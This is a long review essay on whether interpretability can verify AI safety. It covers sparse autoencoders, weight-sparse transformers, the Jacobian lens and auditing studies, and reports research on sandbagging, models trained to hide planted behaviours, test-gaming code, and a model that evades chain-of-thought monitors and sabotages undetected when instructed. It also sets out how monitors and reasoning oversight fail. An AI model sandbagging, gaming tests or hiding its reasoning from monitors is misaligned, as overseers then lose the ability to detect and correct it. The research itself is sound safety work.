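Ignoring the tail is reasonable in debugging, where the investigator usually wants to know the main factor. It is much less reasonable in verification, because a rule that applies only in rare situations could cause a disaster after an inspection has found nothing wrong. Limiting the tail's influence would solve this, but the work on compact proofs shows how hard that is even in a tiny transformer. The successes also provide little evidence about verification, since partial understanding was enough for all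 of them.

### Obstacles to a complete account

The team names several technical reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far off. One is superposition, the overlap between features' directions. Suppose a network has two neurons and three features, and spaces the features' directions evenly around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

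If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, reading along $d_1$ gives 1, but the reading drops to 0.5 if feature 2 is also active. A complete account has to cover this interference. Networks may also spread a feature across several layers, and a tool that studies one layer at a time then finds only part of it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo superposition, and they always leave an error. Larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left over, so at least some of the error consists of things the model represents, and researchers can't disregard it as noise. The team sees no sign that the error will go away.

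Self-repair makes explanations hard to test. Researchers usually test an explanation by deleting a component and seeing what changes, but later components sometimes make up for the loss. Say a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer. If a later component adds 2 extra points once the first is gone, the score falls by only 1, and the researcher will think the deleted component mattered a third as much as it did.

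The length of the tasks models now do also makes their behavior harder to explain. A model chooses each word partly at random, then takes that word as input, along with the results of any tools it calls. Researchers can't use gradients to trace an influence back through a random choice of word, so explaining a model's behavior on a long task means working out how thousands of passes through the network combine.

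Self-repair and long reasoning would remain problems even if researchers knew which features and connections to examine. Superposition and SAE error suggest that researchers often don't know this. One response is to train a different kind of network that keeps its features separate from the start.

### Transformers with almost no connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. (Gao is the researcher who compares interpretability to a debugger.) They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, ending at about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a network connects to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept across many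 neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, freezing everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that predict code equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model was relying on it.

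They then worked out by hand how three circuits operate, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each.

| Task | How the circuit does it | Connections its parts have with the network | Could someone trace it without examples of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right kind of quote mark | Detects the opening mark, records its kind and copies that to the end | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 | The researchers are optimistic |
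| Close a nested list with two brackets instead of one | Averages a signal for open brackets and compares the result with a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the explanation | Probably difficult |
| Remember whether a variable is a set or a string | Marks the place where the variable got its value, then looks that place up | 100 | Possibly difficult |

The last column matters most for verification. An auditor looking for a hidden goal has no examples of it, so they would have to find the circuit by reading the network. The researchers expect this approach to work for only the simplest of the three, even in models built to be readable.

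The bracket circuit is the most convincing result, because it predicted a mistake. Leaving out scale factors, the model judges how deeply nested a list is from

$$\text{signal} = \frac{\text{open brackets so far}}{\text{words and symbols so far}}$$

Two open brackets among 10 symbols give a value of 0.2, but among 40 they give only 0.05. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one. When the researchers tested this, the model did close long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability, which had not been made interpretable, made the same mistake. Although the failure is trivial, the way the researchers found it is significant, because they used an understanding of the mechanism to predict a failure in ordinary models. Defenders of ambitious interpretability have long said it would make such predictions possible.

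These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making it larger while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a frontier model this way.

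They hope instead to use sparse models to study dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quote mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test, on a different task, worked less well.

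Bridging a whole frontier model would take too many resources, so Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception. They say this might not amount to ambitious reverse-engineering but could help a safety case. A pragmatist could fund the project for that reason.

A July 2026 follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examines weight-sparse models one weight at a time and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The zero weights need no explanation, so a large part of such a model is now accounted for in some sense. This is closer to what verification needs than explaining chosen tasks is, because it doesn't depend on anyone having thought of the task. But we could know what each weight does without knowing what the weights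 do together, and dense models are still as hard to interpret as before.

### A small part that may matter more than the rest

Perhaps developers don't need to understand all of a model equally well. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Claude models for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would change the model's final activations, at the same word and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

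$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Multiplying the activations $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ estimates what they tend to make the model output. The model's last step then turns this estimate into a ranked list of words. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while silently working out $3^2 - 2$. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though neither word appeared in the model's output.

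Each word in the model's vocabulary has its own direction at each layer, and usually no more than about 25 are meaningfully active at once. The part of the activations that these few directions can reproduce, which the researchers call the J-space, never accounts for more than 10% of the variation. When the researchers decomposed the model's representations of various concepts, only 6–7% of the typical representation lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remaining 93% or so.

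Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to the difference between thoughts people can report and the processing that keeps their bodies upright. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), co-written by two of the neuroscientists behind the theory that inspired the comparison, describes a good illustration. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in Spanish.

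This suggests a middle course between the two camps. If a model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning, and can't scheme without flexible reasoning, then a developer might need a nearly complete reading of only that small part of the model. The early signs are good, as the lens turned up "fake" and "fictional" during tests when the model had not said it recognised them as tests, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

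The lens can't yet support a claim that something is absent, though. It finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee's team says it captures the underlying structure approximately and incompletely. Nanda adds in the commentary that a concept produced by only one circuit and used by only one other may not appear in the shared space at all. The lens could therefore miss a narrow bad habit, which is the problem of the messy tail again. It also reveals little about how the model computes the variables it stores.

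Nanda nevertheless accepts the central finding, and his review includes a partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swapping concepts worked across languages but failed for poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or Qwen being weaker. On questions that need two facts in sequence, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so that test didn't show that the model reasons through the step. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting explanations of odd behaviour and less useful for confirming them.

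### Whether measured tasks crowd out understanding

Richard Ngo, who defends interpretability as a young science, responded to Google DeepMind's announcement by arguing that demanding a route to impact steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, he argued, could hardly have said how their theories would change the world before they had developed them. He also complained that AI safety researchers in general seem to have given up on solving alignment.

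Ngo later clarified that his complaint about giving up was mostly aimed at other work, such as tests of dangerous capabilities. He finds pragmatic interpretability more principled than that work, but still a step in the same direction. Ambitious interpretability tried to discover something fundamental about how intelligence works. Pragmatic interpretability is nominally engineering, but he fears that in practice it will mostly supply evidence for persuading politicians and company leaders. Work on stopping models from behaving differently in tests could end up as either engineering or persuasion. A shift toward persuasion would be a loss for science, but people who defend interpretability as an aid to coordination would count it as a success.

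Rohin Shah, whom the DeepMind team credits with being right about many of these points before the team was, answered that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. He wanted Ngo to acknowledge that some people do think such work can substantially reduce the risk. He also noted that what Ngo calls engineering includes much of what most people call science. Ngo replied that incremental work can easily do harm too, so relying on it means relying on luck. Shah accepts that any given area has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expects the total effect to be clearly good. They disagree about whether partial measures can together reduce the risk substantially. Someone who thinks they can has a reason to be satisfied with partial understanding.

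Google DeepMind answers the charge by conceding that, in a strictly technical sense, it is giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but it says it feels better than before about its actual goal of making advanced AI go well.

The worry about measurement has some historical support. Ngo argues that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside to improve scores that were easier to measure, though he admits that such stories are easy to construct in hindsight. The evidence from interpretability is better. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which did the Sonnet 4.5 steering, uses measurable tasks to check a finding at the end but doesn't find them much help before then. One project Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a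 direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. Lindsey also worked on the Jacobian lens, where the researchers were looking for what a model can report and discovered that it reasons with the same representations.

Nanda's team at DeepMind usually advises researchers to explore for about two weeks, extend that at most once, and drop the idea if no task can confirm it. Following this advice strictly might well have ended the assistant project. The team concedes that such a project could have gone nowhere if it had started from a proxy task. It defends the advice on the grounds that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, and that most researchers stick with failing ideas too long. That may be right, but it is an impression. The team also admits that breakthroughs may come disproportionately from undirected work, and its members disagree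 about how much of that to do. It agreed with one reader that a project could do without a proxy task if the researchers could explain why none was available and why the work was still worthwhile, but it called this a high bar.

Proxy tasks can mislead as well as distract. A lie detector could score perfectly on one just by recognising written admissions. The best-known auditing game had a similar weakness. The auditors received documents that included the ones used to plant the goal, so some succeeded through what amounted to a clever search, and nobody knows whether that would work on a real hidden goal. Another reader pointed out that writing the start of a model's answer for it may extract secrets only because current models don't detect it. DeepMind tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the real goal. Answering that takes some understanding of the real goal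 that didn't come from the proxy, so a field that worked only on proxy tasks would get worse at choosing them.

### Results that would change minds

Google DeepMind says it would welcome a complicated method from ambitious research if it verifiably worked on an important task where simpler ones had failed. A scaled-up version of the bracket experiment would meet that standard. Researchers would bridge a sparse model to a frontier model in some narrow area, identify a circuit, and use it to predict a dangerous failure that nobody had seen. If the failure then occurred, and other teams had missed it with prompts, probes and steering, it would be hard to keep treating reverse-engineering as just one uncertain approach among several.

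Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which would count against the ambitious side. They propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, which could test this by showing how large the circuits become as the behaviours get harder. If a circuit for something like refusing a request had hundreds of thousands of connections, and neither people nor AI systems could shorten its description without losing its predictive power, a complete account of a frontier model would seem out of reach regardless of effort.

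Pragmatists should be just as worried if their methods kept passing proxy tasks on one generation of models and failing on the next. Steering against evaluation awareness is a good candidate for such a test because developers can repeat it on every new model. They would need scenarios in which they already knew how the model behaves when it believes it is unobserved, because they had planted that behaviour. If steering stopped revealing the behaviour but still made the model mention being tested less often, partial understanding would have produced the false reassurance that the ambitious side fears.

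## Whether looking inside a model beats simpler methods

A developer who wants to detect a model's hidden goal doesn't much care whether the evidence comes from activations or text. If prompting the model, testing it or reading its chain of thought works as well as examining its internals, most justifications for interpretability are much weaker for present models. The case for interpretability would then depend on the simpler methods failing on future models.

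Some of the experiments below compare a complicated white-box tool with a simple one, and others compare white-box tools with black-box ones. A linear probe's win over a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not evidence against looking inside the model, because both tools read its activations.

### Sparse autoencoders against linear probes

Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe that used only a few readable directions should have been less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe the test, in which the team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some of the test prompts used jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a model's refusals) that the probes had never seen. Some harmless prompts also contained harmful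 text, for instance alongside a request for synonyms of its key words.

The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using a single SAE direction couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 directions could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe that read the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one that read the real activations, so the reconstruction left out some of the relevant information.

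The SAE did help the team clean its data. One SAE direction responded to question marks, and it was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this clue and others. The cleaner data probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, so their results depend less on whether any one task suits SAEs. They also made the tasks harder in four ways: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For most of these conditions, they asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. Under normal conditions, the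 practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAEs gave no meaningful improvement under the harder conditions either.

One SAE direction with a readable label detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but it scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The label was accurate for the examples people had used to write it, but it didn't show that the direction didn't respond to French.

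The choice of baseline greatly affected the results. SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat ordinary probes that used only its last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the ordinary probes could use the whole prompt too, the SAE probes won on only 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that this kept happening, although the researchers "really wanted SAEs to win".

They did find one case where the SAE had an advantage. In a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, the classifications from a single SAE direction repeatedly differed from the labels, which were often wrong. An ordinary probe also revealed the wrong labels, but the SAE direction was considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

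Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both of these negative results, so the two are not fully independent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, SAEs with some of their parts fixed at random values matched fully trained ones on measures of interpretability. A readable label for an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that training found a concept the model uses.

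The linear probe, by contrast, compares very well with simpler methods because it needs less compute. Harmful intent is often visible in the prompt's text, so another language model could read the prompt and judge it, but that means running a second model. A probe reuses numbers the first model has already computed. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first layer of monitoring and running more compute-intensive checks on whatever they flag.

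### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is when a model hides its abilities during a test. A developer who missed it might release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tests and three that were benign. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging, but could not train them.

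The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It suspected all three benign models, including one that was in effect a copy of the trusted model it was using for comparison. The only model it judged fit to deploy was Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. Random guessing would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the team did worse than chance, but it gives no sign that it did better.

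The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It had also trained deception probes, a white-box method, which gave Cedar clearly higher scores across many of the tests. Taylor and colleagues consider probes arguably the most successful method at this stage. But the probes also raised false alarms on benign models and failed on the other sandbagger, Oak. The auditors could not establish that the probes were detecting deception, so they largely ignored the results, including the correct one for Cedar.

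The blue team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test, it fine-tuned a model on one correct worked answer. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its verdict on that model. Later analysis showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the one test where it was sandbagging, but the team had run out of time to try it. The team ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. Training also raised some benign models' scores, by 10 points in one case, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

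So the most effective method needed the model's weights but no understanding of what they do. But it requires correct answers to train on, which are harder to get for open-ended work than for a benchmark. A model that sandbags because of its own goals might also resist such training better than these models did.

The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they knew the answers. Some of the most active directions in the sandbaggers had suspicious labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the ordinary model that both sandbaggers came from, the most active direction during the tests had a label about refusing an unethical request. A blue team that saw this could easily have mistaken the ordinary model for a sandbagger. The researchers disagree about whether SAEs would have helped.

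### Which tools help an auditing agent

A game with five models and one team can't measure how much each tool contributes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, so that they could repeat the audit thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each version not to confess.

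The agent could always chat with the model. The researchers added one further tool at a time and ran 16 audits for each model. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text | No | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
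| The agent's side writes the start of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Honesty steering hurt the agent's performance because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Other white-box tools did better. On the models that were easiest to audit, adding one raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

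SAEs added little overall but helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws. For one of these models, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, which pointed it to features about AI governance. But it did better with a tool that translates activations into short descriptions (14 of 16) and with two black-box tools (15 of 16).

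The comparison is less one-sided than the table suggests. The three best tools each came with a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without the helper none of them beat ordinary chat. The SAE and the translation tool worked from 50 generic prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues worked to filter the white-box output, but nobody knows how well these tools would do if a helper looked for prompts that made the internals more revealing. The agent also failed to use good evidence. For one model, which cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, the SAE showed features about the format of programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding.

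Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often a method would wrongly flag a model without one. The behaviours also came from narrow fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces in a model's activations than a goal that develops over a whole training run. Clearer traces would favour white-box tools, but black-box tools still performed better.

### When a weaker tool is worth having

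Defenders of interpretability can accept these results and answer that a tool need not be the best to be useful. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of deceptive models, and a developer investigates whenever either raises an alarm. The chance that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

If their errors are independent, this is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same models, it is $0.2 \times 1$, or 20%, and the second detector adds nothing. A much worse detector that missed 60% of models, independently of the first, would lower the joint rate to 12%, so it would be more useful to this developer than a second good detector that missed the same models as the first.

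AuditBench contains an example of this, though both methods in it are black-box. The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri's transcripts than with chat alone. But with the transcripts it identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat, while it identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, compared with 60 with chat. An auditor who could run two audits would probably do better to use each method once than to use chat twice, at least for models that defer to users.

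Nanda's team at Google DeepMind expects tools based on internals to complement standard methods in this way. That is plausible, but researchers need to measure it. There is a hint of it in the sandbagging game, where prompting made the auditors suspicious of Oak but not Cedar, while the probes pointed to Cedar but not Oak. However, combining the methods can also combine their false alarms. If the blue team had flagged every model implicated by either its own judgment or the probes, it would have flagged all five. If it had flagged only the models implicated by both, it would have cleared both sandbaggers.

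### The chain of thought as a rival

Reading the chain of thought has been the strongest competitor to interpretability. A network with 100 layers can do roughly 100 sequential steps of computation before it produces a word. If it writes 1,000 words of reasoning and reads them back as it goes, it can do up to 100,000 steps. On a hard enough task, the model has to write down some of its intermediate results, which people or other models can read without special tools. In 2025 Google DeepMind found this reasoning surprisingly faithful, especially on the most complex tasks.

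Researchers already knew that monitoring a model's reasoning might not keep working, because training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks could teach it to leave things out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, coauthored a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that monitoring a model's chain of thought had become less reliable. GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. Forkast gives the score for this control as 60.9%, up from 16.1%. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

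The worst of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide. But OpenAI's standard tests also showed a decrease, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI has seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but some harmful actions also need little reasoning.

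OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. But if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, a monitor whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40% would raise half as many flags even if the model behaved as before. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because OpenAI has other evidence of better alignment, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope. Still, developers would like a measure that doesn't get worse when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

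A change in model design may make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. A model that looped ten times through 100 layers could take about 1,000 steps without writing anything down. The experts Fortune cites were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

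All this increases the need for better white-box tools without improving the existing ones. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and these could include training on worked answers or the prompting tools that did best in AuditBench. The sandbagging game is the closest test of whether tools can detect a model that underperforms without revealing it in its text. In that game, the probes caught one of two models.

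In 2025, Google DeepMind expected companies to move to models that reason in vectors instead of words. It considered it a high priority to find a replacement for the chain of thought, such as a way to translate the vectors back into language. It also warned that nobody could yet tell which experimental model designs resembled the ones companies would eventually use. Researchers who start now may therefore build tools for the wrong kind of model, though they may start too late if they wait to find out.

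### What would count as a fair win

Orgad and colleagues want to judge interpretability by the decisions it leads to outside the field, and they count only decisions that people would not otherwise have made. They call work that guides such decisions actionable, and rate it on how precisely it specifies an action and how well people have tested whether the action helps. A paper that said only "This could inform safety research" would score low on both.

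Under Orgad and colleagues' checklist, a method should show results on large models and realistic data. It should also beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, keep working when the setting changes, and have its intended effect without damaging the model's other abilities. Many methods would fail to beat the baselines. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled language models better than interpretability methods did.

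They don't demand that every project meet this standard, since exploratory work can lead to useful methods later. For example, an early account of how certain layers store facts had no immediate use, but it gave other researchers ideas for editing what a model knows. A standard that required every paper to beat prompting would have excluded it. The standard is much harder to object to when applied to a tool that a developer already wants to rely on.

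The hardest condition to check is that people would not have made the decision otherwise. Finding the question marks with an SAE led Google DeepMind's team to change its dataset, but the team might have found them with a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in other datasets by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at what activated it most. Reporting only what researchers found with an SAE therefore doesn't show whether they needed it.

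For hidden goals, a fair trial would give two groups of auditors the same models, hours and computing power, but allow only one group to use internals. Some models would have no hidden goal, as in the sandbagging game, and some of those with one would show no sign of it in their chains of thought. Both groups would have helpers to generate prompts, and would choose their methods on separate practice models. If auditors without internals classified 80% of models correctly and those with them 90%, the trial would need about 200 independent audits per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The organisers should also publish which models each group got wrong, because the group using internals might do no better overall but still catch the ones the other group missed.

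## How the length of AI timelines changes the ranking of the justifications

Within a year or two, researchers could run a trial comparing auditors with and without access to a model's internals. A near-complete account of how a frontier model works might take ten years or fifty, or might be impossible. So two people who agree about all the evidence on interpretability can still disagree about which work is worth doing if one expects advanced AI in 2029 and the other expects it in 2050.

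### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasts published in 2026 differ by decades, partly because the forecasters are predicting different events. In July, for example, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032.

The Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) in 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. But to count as AGI, a system has to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so one that outdid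 nearly all programmers and biologists but was a mediocre lawyer wouldn't qualify. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The forecasting group AI Futures tracks the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would grow 40- to 64-fold in two years. METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with a 50% success rate. If the trend held, by March 2028 models would complete half of the tasks that take a person four to six months of full-time work. Both the trend and the starting point are uncertain, since METR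 considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

This trend and the institute's dates could both be right. A model might do months of software work in 2028 and still be worse than a good professional at some desk job in 2045. The date that matters for safety research is when a model could do catastrophic harm that its developers couldn't stop, which could come well before AI meets the institute's definition.

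### Amodei's race and the 2027 goal

In April 2025 Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, like an MRI scan. But he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By these estimates, interpretability would become reliable between 2030 and 2035, possibly years after such AI arrives. He didn't consider the race all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability helps to diagnose some problems.

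Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also called for more researchers to join the field, and for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He thought it was too early to require the scans themselves, because nobody could say what such a law should contain. He also wanted export controls on chips to China, which he expected to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use to get interpretability ready.

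By December 2026, Anthropic had made interpretability a working part of its audits. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes how Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 with a tool that translates activations into written explanations. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but the translations included "safety evaluation context". In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool indicated that the model recognized the test more than 5% of the time, though in most of them the model almost never said so.

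That is progress on one kind of problem. To know that a method detects most problems, a developer would need a representative sample of the problems models really have and the method's miss rate on them, and nobody has either. The available evidence looks unfavourable. In AuditBench, the white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones even on planted faults, and Anthropic's white-box findings about the Mythos 5 incident were inconclusive. If "by 2027" means the start of the year, Anthropic has almost certainly missed the goal. If it means the end, about a year remains, and Anthropic could still meet a weaker version of the goal, in which interpretability and other methods together find most serious problems.

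According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on a long-term programme to understand networks fully. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some new basic science. One reason is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing their thoughts down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Another is that real incidents need investigating, and the investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

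This work would be no less urgent if AGI were 30 years away, because neither of these reasons depends on a forecast of AGI. The incidents have already happened, and people already rely on written reasoning that is becoming less informative.

### Whether ambitious work could finish sooner

The estimate of how long full understanding would take could also be wrong. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who now works at Goodfire, argued that networks are much easier to read than the field believes. His best example, described in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, is a neuron in an image model that responds to foxes' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited it as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy objects. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables,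 but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. With current AI tools, he estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons have one main meaning. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes a preliminary figure of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, counted slightly differently.

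Some people at OpenAI greeted this as a historic moment, while interpretability researchers were much calmer. Showing that a neuron has one main meaning falls far short of explaining it completely. The sample is large enough, since chance alone would rarely shift a figure of 70% from 500 neurons by more than about four points. Mowshowitz thinks the work is good, but that the old and new percentages measure different things and that the work doesn't show interpretability will soon be solved. Nanda objects that a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could, when active together, be part of a plan to take over the world.

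According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Cammarata claims only that interpretability "might be far more tractable, possibly in the near term". The article is enthusiastic about the result but warns that he may be wrong about what it means. One could reasonably take the result as evidence that ambitious work is more likely to succeed eventually, but it is much weaker evidence that the work will succeed by 2030.

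### Google DeepMind's ten-year horizon

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It is uncertain about timelines, but it thinks AGI in two to five years is likely enough that it particularly values work that would be useful in that window. If the first truly dangerous systems come that soon, the team expects them to be fairly similar to current language models, which should make experiments on current models more informative.

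The team accepts that someone confident of very long timelines wouldn't share some of its urgency, but the team would keep much of its approach even if AGI were 20 years away. It believes that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers who get regular feedback make faster progress for the same effort. This argument doesn't depend on short timelines, so a researcher could reject them and still want a measurable result every few months.

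Ngo objects to considering only plans expected to work within ten years, which he thinks would have given even Newton or Darwin a sense of scarcity. His objection is strong if advanced AI is decades away. If it is four years away, even a deep theory that takes fifteen years to develop will come too late to help make it safe.

In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda said the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead because researchers can't overcome the technical and practical barriers before competition pushes companies to deploy AI at or above human level. Wiblin summarized Nanda's change of view as going from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal". Preferring the second would be sensible for someone with little time, but the same person might choose differently if they had 30 years.

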